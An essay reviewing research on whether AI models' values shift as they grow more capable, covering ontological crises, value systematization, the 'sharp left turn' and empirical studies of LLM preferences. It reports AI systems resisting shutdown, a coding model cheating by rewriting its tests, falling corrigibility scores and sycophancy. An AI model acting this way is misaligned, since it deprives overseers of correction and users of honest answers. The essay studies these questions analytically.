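In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose programmers defined its goal in terms of its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, and has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

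De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely that state is to correspond to each state in the old one, then averages the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A program finds the probabilities by searching for a pair of translations between the models, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible.

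He tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor four squares long. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

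If the goal had been to stand in the old third square, the same translation would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. But if the old square mattered because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should go to the middle. In the old corridor, two steps from the left and one step from the right were the same place, so the old goal doesn't determine which new square is correct.

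De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models. The search also got stuck on several different answers, and he reported the best of ten runs. Defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since those inputs stay the same when the agent's theories change. He dislikes this approach because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

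A language model's concepts can become ambiguous in a similar way, even though nobody writes its utility function by hand. Suppose a model learns to protect privacy by leaving out names and addresses. A more capable successor knows that a birth date, a sex and a postcode together often identify a single person. Leaving those out too would protect people, but it would hinder a lot of ordinary medical statistics, and the old examples don't cover the case.

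Supporters of the fixed-target view would reply that the target was always to keep people from being identified, and the new model understands better how that happens. This seems right for privacy, because most people agree on its purpose. The reply is less convincing when people disagree about the purpose of an old concept. In those cases the target does not define the new outcome's worth, so a better model has no error to reduce.

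### Reflection

A model might also change its values by thinking about them, or training might change them in much the same way. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physicists learning to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

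The agent has to trade simplicity against *conservatism*, Ngo's term for preserving the values it already has. Suppose a model decides 100 familiar cases using separate rules about candour, tact and obedience, and a single concern for the user's long-term good would give the same answer in 95 of them. Adopting that single concern would simplify the model's values but reverse five decisions, and the model may have felt strongly about all five, as far as its choices show. Ngo mentions someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever that is useful.

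He worries about AIs that begin with a mixture of good and bad values. An AI that likes emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might merge the two into a desire for influence over people. But obedience and human morality might merge into a desire to do what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions, which sounds fine. Training could cause values to merge, because neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Or the model could reason about how to resolve conflicts between its values, and later training could build its conclusions into the weights.

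Training can also push values in the other direction, from general to specific. If an AI values acquiring resources in general, and its developers then train it only on tasks where money is the resource, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo calls this value concretization. He also expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial networks have far more capacity and data than a brain. He acknowledges that the whole idea is speculative.

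A commenter on the essay saw little reason for an agent to do any of this. If it values three things for their own sake, a fourth that roughly generates all three is at most a shortcut, and the agent should keep checking the shortcut against what it really values. This is close to Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals. Ngo replied that the original values are usually too vague to protect as they are. Someone with several moral rules may have no way to decide between two that conflict, and may not know exactly what counts as a lie. Making the rules precise enough to use will change them. Ngo's reply is more convincing for loose, conflicting values, which are probably the only kind that language models have.

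A little evidence now exists on what models do when they can revise themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started from an empty prompt and could draft new versions, try them out in test conversations, adopt one, or declare that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model to become happier. In others the instruction was to become better, or there was no particular goal.

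Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted, in one case through more than 100 revisions. The other results depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. When asked to improve itself, xAI's Grok-4 kept adding to its list of values, which is the opposite of systematization. At one point it inserted the words "health literacy" and called the change "a genuine step forward".

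Stroganov also had models compare answers written under successive prompts without knowing which was which. For GPT-4o, the judge showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, so the rewriting made no difference it could detect. The experiment changed only the prompts, not the weights, and a prompt could keep the word "honesty" while changing it from an end into a means. Still, a strong pull towards a few simple values should have shown up in more of these runs, so on this evidence current models don't have one.

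### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares combined several of these ideas in *A central AI alignment problem*, which argues that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects some team to eventually build a system that generalises far enough beyond its training to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the system's good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow.

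His model for this is human evolution. When people became able to reason about leaving descendants, they kept eating and having sex because of the drives they had inherited rather than for that purpose, and they invented contraception.

Soares describes good thinking as an "attractor well", meaning that a system that gets close to it will tend to move the rest of the way. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make plans that work, because a single logical structure underlies those lessons. But that structure doesn't determine what the system uses its abilities for, and Soares argues that nothing comparable pulls that towards what people want.

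He illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training succeeds, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. Its training against wishful thinking still works in new domains, because wishful thinking is a mistake in any domain, but its training to accept being shut down stops working, because a system that is still running can achieve more of almost any goal.

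Treating goals as a free parameter supports only part of this conclusion. It implies that greater capability won't correct a system's goals, but not that it will change them. To predict a breakdown, Soares also needs the incentive to avoid shutdown, which matters only if the system plans toward some other goal and accepts shutdown merely out of habit. If allowing shutdown is one of the system's goals, better planning will make it better at allowing shutdown. The argument therefore depends on what the system learned from ambiguous training, well before any leap in capability. Pope's objection to the evolutionary comparison would also remove Soares's main example.

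Soares says two things could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his picture, or systems that pass important capability thresholds without any such turn. He doesn't think success on moral questions is much evidence against his view, since he expected it. He also admits that most of the early warning he expects has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He finds this inconvenient, and it makes his view hard to test in advance.

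### How much a system learns by itself

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) tries to reconcile Soares with critics such as Pope and Millidge. He thinks the critics are picturing an AI that people supervise closely, while Soares is picturing one that learns by itself.

Byrnes breaks learning of the second kind into three parts: coming up with ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. A system that can learn this way in every field will keep discovering new options and ways of thinking, which will keep putting it in situations unlike its training. Its abilities should survive because experiments and logic continue to expose its false beliefs, but nothing exposes bad values in the same way.

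Millidge's point that judging is easier than doing holds while people supervise the AI. Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one and could teach an AI to be against it too. If the AI discovers something strange, people can also tell it what they think of the discovery.

Byrnes accepts Pope's criticism of the evolutionary comparison and offers a different one, in which a designer called Ev builds human beings 100,000 years ago and gives them drives that suit life in Africa at the time. She comes back today to find people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ice cream is a new way to satisfy an old drive. Taking the appetite drug is closer to reflection, since people are overriding a drive they would rather not have. Even if Ev had designed carefully, all this could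 have surprised her, because people kept inventing things she hadn't thought of.

Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, because he expects developers to build systems that learn this way and doubts that people will keep up with them. When he wrote, he judged that publicly available models didn't yet learn this way to any significant degree. They could build on an idea within one conversation, but for anything more lasting they relied on training that people organised. Models have since become much more autonomous, so his judgement no longer describes how much supervision they get. His account still usefully predicts that two equally capable models should differ in how far their values move if one of them chooses what it learns from and people choose for the other.

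### Changed values and exposed ones

A new choice doesn't always mean new effective values, because the old ranking may have implied it all along.

| Mechanism | Do the effective values change? | What it predicts that the fixed-target view doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| New options | No | Conduct changes abruptly when an ability arrives, and changes back if developers block the option |
| Ambiguous training | Not when one model meets a new situation, but possibly when developers train a replacement | Strong apparent preferences reverse in situations unlike training, and a few clarifying examples prevent it |
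| New concepts | Yes, where the old goal has several reasonable translations | Capable models disagree about cases that the old concept never covered, and more capability doesn't bring them together |
| Reflection | Yes | A few general values explain more of the choices, and firm exceptions to them disappear |

New options are a problem for the fixed-target view only if developers hope the target is what they intended. In that case they should expect steady improvement, and the sudden drop contradicts that expectation.

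Researchers could test whether an upgrade changed a model's values or only exposed them by giving the older, weaker model the ability it lacks. In the coding example, they could give it a working script that rewrites the tests and explain what the script does. If the weak model runs the script, the strong model's cheating came from a ranking of outcomes that both models had. If it rejects the script and repairs the program, the two models rank the outcomes differently, and the new ability can't fully explain the cheating.

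Claims about reflection need more care, because a model that chooses less randomly will also fit a short list of general values better. Exceptions that the older model made reliably are more informative. If it reliably refused to lie even where lying would have helped the user, and its successor reliably lies in the same cases, less randomness can't explain the difference.

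## The case that models have no fixed values to keep or lose

Both views so far assume that a model has a ranking of outcomes, which an upgrade either keeps or changes. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. First, the ranking that researchers recover may depend on the question they asked as much as on the model. Second, even a complete record of a model's choices may not reveal its values, because different values, combined with different levels of competence, can produce the same choices.

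### The same choice inside a different task

Researchers who fit rankings usually check that rewording a question or reordering its options makes little difference. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around the question instead. They asked five models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, and to choose between two options as part of it. A neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

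In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts produced different choices. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 cases, and also in 37% of the cases for Llama 3.3 70B alone. When the researchers paraphrased that model's questions, only 10% of the tests were significant. Changing the temperature gave 5%, the rate expected by chance at the significance threshold they used.

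All five models also shifted in the same direction, favouring countries in the Global South more than usual in video scripts and countries in the Global North more than usual in the neutral version. A bare question is therefore one more context, and here its results were near one end of the range.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems, and the model's own shutdown or modification. The researchers fitted a separate utility model for each context. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Much of that agreement comes from easy cases, since almost any ranking will put curing Alzheimer's far above nuclear war. Closer comparisons were less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6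 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. A uniform change in noise can't explain these differences.

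The size of the effect is harder to judge. The highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if context makes no difference. The ratio is also unstable when one outcome is barely better than no change. If that outcome's utility goes from 0.1 to 0.3, every rate measured against it changes threefold. This probably explains some of the most extreme results, in which the rate for one pair in twenty changed by a factor of about 38 or more.

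Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. A model that picks an option for a Reddit post may be predicting what such a post would say, while its own ranking of the options stays the same. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants to predict what a model will do, since models in use nearly always have a task.

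### Improving one option by degrees

Anyone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models meet this standard. They took outcomes from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best, changing only one property. They kept 100 of these "ladders", each with versions that GPT-5.5 had ranked in the intended order.

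Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. A curve passes if it never falls, so it fails if, for example, the model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the better fifth version 45% of the time.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices between a version and an unrelated outcome often didn't reflect that ranking.

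The test is strict, since a single dip in six steps is enough to fail. The best-fitting curve that never falls still explained about 93% of the variation on average, so most failures were small departures from a rising trend. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the smallest share of any configuration. Many of its passes may come from choices that never changed, which can be coherent if the comparison statement is much better or worse than anything on the ladder.

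Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't be simple noise, because noise would affect every subject equally. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on ladders about life and species, compared with 38% on ladders about personal freedom. But noise reverses more choices when two options are close in value, so it could easily affect some subjects more than others. The two categories were also small, with four and three ladders respectively. A more cautious reading is that small differences in wording often reverse close choices. If so, a close choice that flips after an upgrade is weak evidence of new values.

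### Preferences that don't motivate

A ranking might pass all these tests and still have little to do with how a model behaves. Zhou and Ackerman, whose rankings predicted stated choices so accurately, tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese, as entries in a competition. They promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

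| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its entry won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do excellent work | The same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The margin of error for the 51.2% figure includes 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The appeal to do excellent work helped in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce a benefit either.

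Models may have real preferences that training keeps out of their work. Developers train assistants to do good work for whoever asks, as a conscientious translator would whether or not she likes the client's favourite charity. The models did do worse work for harmful causes, which complicates this explanation, but that may be a by-product of training them to refuse harmful requests.

The rankings predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's effective values may therefore differ between kinds of choice. An upgrade could change a model's one-letter answers without changing how hard the model works, or the reverse.

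### Separating wants from competence

The problem of inference would remain even if a model's choices were perfectly stable. Suppose an agent always takes a kayak when it could have had a parrot. Here are two explanations:

- It wants the kayak, and it picks whatever it wants most.
- It wants the parrot, and it picks whatever it wants least.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. If we reverse both the sign of the reward function and the way the planner responds to it, the behaviour stays the same. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the two explanations always predict the same action. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

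The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and the perverse explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the sensible one. Some empty explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for what to do in each situation, or that it wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it does.

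Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a short program can turn a description of the behaviour into one of the empty explanations. This proves that an empty explanation is never much longer than the simplest explanation of any kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because it also has to specify where the agent makes mistakes and how large they are.

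The proof concerns human preferences but applies to any agent, so it bears directly on the dispute about upgrades. In the earlier example, one model explains a bug and its successor repairs it. Their choices alone don't establish whether the successor pursues the same wants more competently, as supporters of a fixed target believe, or different wants equally well, as their opponents believe.

A utility model avoids this problem by assuming an answer. Thurstone's model, for instance, assumes that an agent picks what it values more, apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. Thurstone's assumption rules out the perverse parrot-lover, but it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference. If an AI model likes difficult tasks but consistently underestimates the difficulty of legal ones,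 the fitted utilities will show a dislike of legal work.

Researchers can look for such mistakes by giving the older model what it lacks, as with the script that rewrites the tests. Here they could correct its ratings of the tasks' difficulty and see whether it then chose as its successor does. This would only add more behaviour, which a contrived enough explanation could also fit. The experiment works if the model treats a fact it has been given in the same way as one it has worked out. That assumption seems modest, though some models may defer to whatever is in the prompt.

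An upgrade can help decide between the two explanations of the kayak. Both fit the present agent, but a more competent agent would keep taking the kayak if the first is right and switch to the parrot if the second is. This test requires an upgrade that improves competence without changing what the agent wants. Researchers can't assume that a new release leaves wants unchanged, because that is the point in dispute.

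### Consistent errors and random ones

A sceptic might also expect capable models to fail at random more often than they pursue a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked into this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". If a program written by a model passes a test in 24 runs out of 30, the total error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so the share is 80%. If the program never passes, the share is zero. For a pass-or-fail test, the share is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the model tried again.

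The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance's share was higher in the longer attempts, although their accuracy was about the same. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

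Size had a less consistent effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on a general-knowledge exam. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Both bias and variance shrank with size, but bias shrank faster on the hardest questions.

The same thing happened in a small artificial experiment. Networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

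Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steadily pursuing a bad goal. The LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. He points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't coherently pursue goals he opposes. He also objects that the small networks in the artificial experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

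Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would be in a much better position because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies and over time. Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary after the criticism, and it now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

These results support the sceptical view less than the paper's title suggests. A model whose answers scatter around the right one still has a target on average, and the fixed-target view predicts a rapid fall in bias. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, so they measured competence more than values.

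When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time. This is the closest thing to evidence that a model lacks values, but the researchers chose the example because it was among the most variable, and an even split could also mean the model is indifferent.

The paper's method also can't rule out that a model consistently pursues a bad goal. The paper divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. It raises the concern that, if developers specify the objective badly, the second part will come to dominate as the other sources of error shrink.

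### What a comparison can still detect

The broad stability that Trhlik and colleagues found is good evidence against the claim that models have no values at all, since a ranking that correlates at 0.96 across five contexts contains something that persists. It is weaker evidence that close calls and exchange rates are stable.

But researchers can detect a change even if neither model has a single correct value. Suppose an older model's exchange rate between two goods is 10 in a news article and 25 in a Reddit post, while its successor's rates are 20 and 50. Neither model has one fixed rate, yet the upgrade has doubled the rate in both contexts. If the successor's rate in the Reddit post were still 25, the upgrade would have changed the rate only in news articles.

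The comparison carries over to other contexts only if a change of context affects both models in roughly the same way. Some evidence suggests that it does. The Claude models in Anthropic's welfare test kept their order under every wording, and all five models in the country experiment shifted in the same direction in video scripts. But the models weren't equally sensitive to context, which significantly changed the choices of Llama 3.1 8B in 15 of 60 tests and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33.

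In a further experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each and ranked the models by the emotions and personality traits in their writing. The rankings from different contexts had an agreement of only 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. But the models' scores were so close that small shifts could easily reorder them. Successive versions of one model may be just as close, so researchers who compare them should use several contexts and test the same version twice to see how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

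## Whether larger models come to prefer the same things

One way to test these views is to order many models by ability and see which ones agree. Suppose all models share one ranking of outcomes, and weaker models express it with more random error. A strong model's measured ranking might correlate with the shared one at 0.9 and a weak model's at 0.5. If the models' errors are independent, the correlation between any two models' measured rankings is the product of their correlations with the shared ranking.

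| Pair of models | If all share one ranking | If the ranking changes with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 0.81 | High |
| A strong and a weak model | 0.45 | Low |
| Two weak models | 0.25 | High, unless their choices are too noisy to measure |

If weak and strong models share a ranking, a weak model should agree more with a strong model than with another weak one. If ability changes the ranking in the same way for every developer's models, the weak model should agree more with the other weak one. Sceptics would expect neither pattern, because they think the results depend mostly on how researchers ask the questions.

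### Agreement in stated preferences

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utility models to the choices of 23 AI models (18 open and 5 proprietary). They mostly ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so "with scale" in their results largely means "with higher exam scores".

The better models contradicted themselves less. Random answers would produce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did this less than 1% of the time. When the researchers compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models, they found that similarity between models' utilities rose substantially with exam score, even when the models came from different developers.

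Random error can't easily explain all of this. GPT-4o mini's average utilities hardly changed with temperature, so randomness in its word choices has little effect on them (much smaller models may be less stable). A weak model can also misunderstand an outcome. It may not know, for example, how a rise in interest rates would affect people, and asking it ten times won't fix that. On the fixed-target view, such errors shrink as models improve, so the models' rankings should converge.

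The list of outcomes also makes some agreement easy. It includes "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and a model only has to understand the asteroid strike to rank it last. The overall similarity could therefore rise a lot while models still disagreed about closer choices. Similarly, Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable when they changed the context, but exchange rates did not.

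Models may also converge on preferences their developers didn't intend. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI presumably didn't want. The estimate magnifies small differences in utility, because the fitted curves flatten as the number of lives grows. If the slope a of both countries' curves were 0.1, a utility gap of only 0.23 would produce an exchange rate of ten.

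### Attitudes to power and to being changed

The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and correlated those scores with each model's utilities. Models with better exam results were more strongly opposed to coercive power, which relies on physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this preference showed no trend with exam results.

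A drop in random error could explain why opposition to coercive power grew, but it should also have strengthened the preference for non-coercive power, which stayed level. So something besides random error probably changed, perhaps the amount of training against violence.

The researchers also measure *corrigibility*, here a model's willingness to have its values changed. They take two outcomes, such as a horse and a kayak, and record which one the model prefers and by how much. They then add a new outcome, a future in which that preference has flipped. The severity of the reversal is the original gap in utility. They do this for many pairs, fit the utilities again with the reversals included, and correlate each reversal's severity with its utility. This correlation is the corrigibility score, and a strongly negative one means that the model particularly dislikes losing its firmest preferences.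 Scores fell as models became more capable.

A model can get a low score without minding change very much. Suppose the average outcome has a utility of 0, and three reversals have severities of 1, 2 and 3. A model that gives them utilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 scores −1, the lowest possible score, though it hardly minds any of them. A model that gives them −3.0, −3.1 and −2.9 scores 0.5, though it strongly dislikes all three. Random error also pulls scores towards zero, so weak models may seem more willing to change only because they answer less consistently.

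These are stated preferences as well. The model picks A or B when asked whether it would rather see a preference flip or, say, receive a kayak, and nobody then alters its weights. To measure resistance, researchers would have to give the model a chance to prevent a change, for instance by misleading the people training it, and see whether it did so. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting. Their findings are closer to the first step in Omohundro's argument, in which an agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals.

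### Earlier results on power and flattery

Researchers had reported similar trends before. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of test questions, then tested models of seven sizes on them, from 810 million to 52 billion weights. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* reports that larger models more often gave answers that favoured gaining power. One question was whether the model would run for mayor of a small town whose people believed it would bring great improvements. A helpful person might well say yes, so the trend is less sinister than it sounds. The researchers had also trained the models to be helpful without the usual training to be harmless.

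They tested for flattery by generating thousands of biographies of liberals and conservatives and putting one before each question, such as a choice between bigger and smaller government. Models with more than about 10 billion weights increasingly gave the answer that the person described would want, and further training on human feedback made little difference. The blog's explanation is that all the models were trying to please, but the small ones couldn't work out what the user wanted to hear. If so, the larger models behaved differently but had the same aim as the small ones.

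The blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that such tendencies belong to the "Assistant" character that a model plays, and that the same model could play others. Mazeika and colleagues provide support for this in an exercise where a model answered as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Comparing models of different sizes therefore means comparing their default characters. The default character is still worth measuring because most people use it, but a larger model's answers may differ only because it learned a different pattern for how an AI assistant talks.

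A model's size is now a poor predictor of whether it defers to users. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions with right answers. Every model, regardless of size or family, was most accurate when the user offered a correct opinion and least accurate when the user offered an incorrect one.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues' test is more direct because their 20 models had to start on whatever they chose. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

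In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between a set of small tasks and a set twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). For each kind, the researchers fitted a curve of how often the model picked the shorter set as the amount of writing grew. They subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. The difference would be zero for a model that merely disliked long answers.

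The gap was wider in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, it correlated at 0.83 with a general index of AI capability. Among the nine that never reason first, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

Weak models probably didn't misjudge which set was longer, because the prompt gave the number of items in each. Part of the trend may come from a habit of choosing by position. A model that always takes the first option will pick the shorter set about half the time for every kind of task, so its choices show no gap between kinds of task even if it dislikes tedium. Some of the weaker models had strong position habits in the other experiments. When choosing between work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias toward the first one equivalent to a 964-point lead in chess ratings.

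The models agreed fairly well about which questions they would rather answer. Across ten categories of question, the median rank correlation between two models was 0.79. Most models liked explaining concepts, and all of them disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. Across the 200 individual questions, the median was only 0.63, partly because scores for single questions are noisier than category averages. The study's design also raised the category correlation somewhat, because the researchers based one category on essays that models had written when free to write anything, and nearly every model liked that category best.

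All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. By the fitted ratings, such a question would be chosen over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids giving bad news without flattering anyone. Developers who want honest and helpful assistants have no reason to aim for it. If models are approaching a common target here, it is probably an accidental result of their training signals.

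### Strong models resembling other strong models

Agreement was weaker for professional work. The median correlation was 0.53 across nine sectors of the economy and 0.46 across individual assignments, and some pairs of models had almost uncorrelated preferences. Wang and colleagues also noticed that weak models tended to agree more with each other, as did strong models.

This result bears most directly on whether values change with ability. If all models shared one ranking and weaker models just made more independent errors, two weak models would agree least, so the result appears to favour a ranking that changes. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers describe a visible tendency in their grid of correlations but don't test it statistically. With only nine sectors to rank, the correlation between two models must reach about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

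They suggest two possible causes: strong and weak models may go through different kinds of training, or some preferences may emerge only in more capable models. These are hard to distinguish in their sample because the six weakest models all answered without reasoning first, while the six strongest all had reasoning available, and the weak models were generally older. For example, more capable models rated software work more highly, with a correlation of 0.68 between that rating and scores on a graduate-level science exam across 15 models, but developers have also trained recent models heavily on coding.

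Supporters of a fixed target could also reply that weak models may make the same mistakes. If weak models all took a long description to mean a dull assignment, their rankings would agree with each other and differ from those of strong models, even if every model wanted interesting work. Telling the weak models how interesting each assignment is would help test this explanation.

### Separating size from data and training

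A larger model may also have newer data, more post-training and a different developer than a smaller one. Mazeika and colleagues think that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence they found. Companies train on much of the same text, and larger models learn it more thoroughly. If they are right, the convergence doesn't show what a larger model would value if it had learned from different text.

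Similar post-training could also make models agree. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, with no change in its size. If several developers reward roughly the same good behavior, their models could end up with similar preferences largely regardless of capability. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues shows what the finished assistants preferred before post-training, which would help separate the effects of post-training and capability.

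Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate size statistically. He gave 75 versions of models, with between 270 million and a trillion weights, thousands of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. (For proprietary models, he used published estimates of size.) From each model's answers, he calculated how much nine factors, such as age, species and the number of people, affected its choices. He then measured the distance D between these nine effects and the average effects in an earlier experiment with people around the world. The distance shrank as the number of weights S grew:

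D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Models with ten times as many weights were about 21% closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many. The relationship held after controlling for model family, and release date explained nothing further. This is some evidence that size itself matters, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a change over time would have been hard to detect.

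Less noise could produce this result without any change in priorities. A model with exactly the human priorities that answered at random half the time would show all nine effects at half their human size. If it answered at random only 40% of the time, it would be 20% closer to people, which is nearly the whole gain from a tenfold increase in size. Takemoto also found that larger models varied less in their distance from people, but he leaves open whether they are converging on one moral profile or just becoming more consistent.

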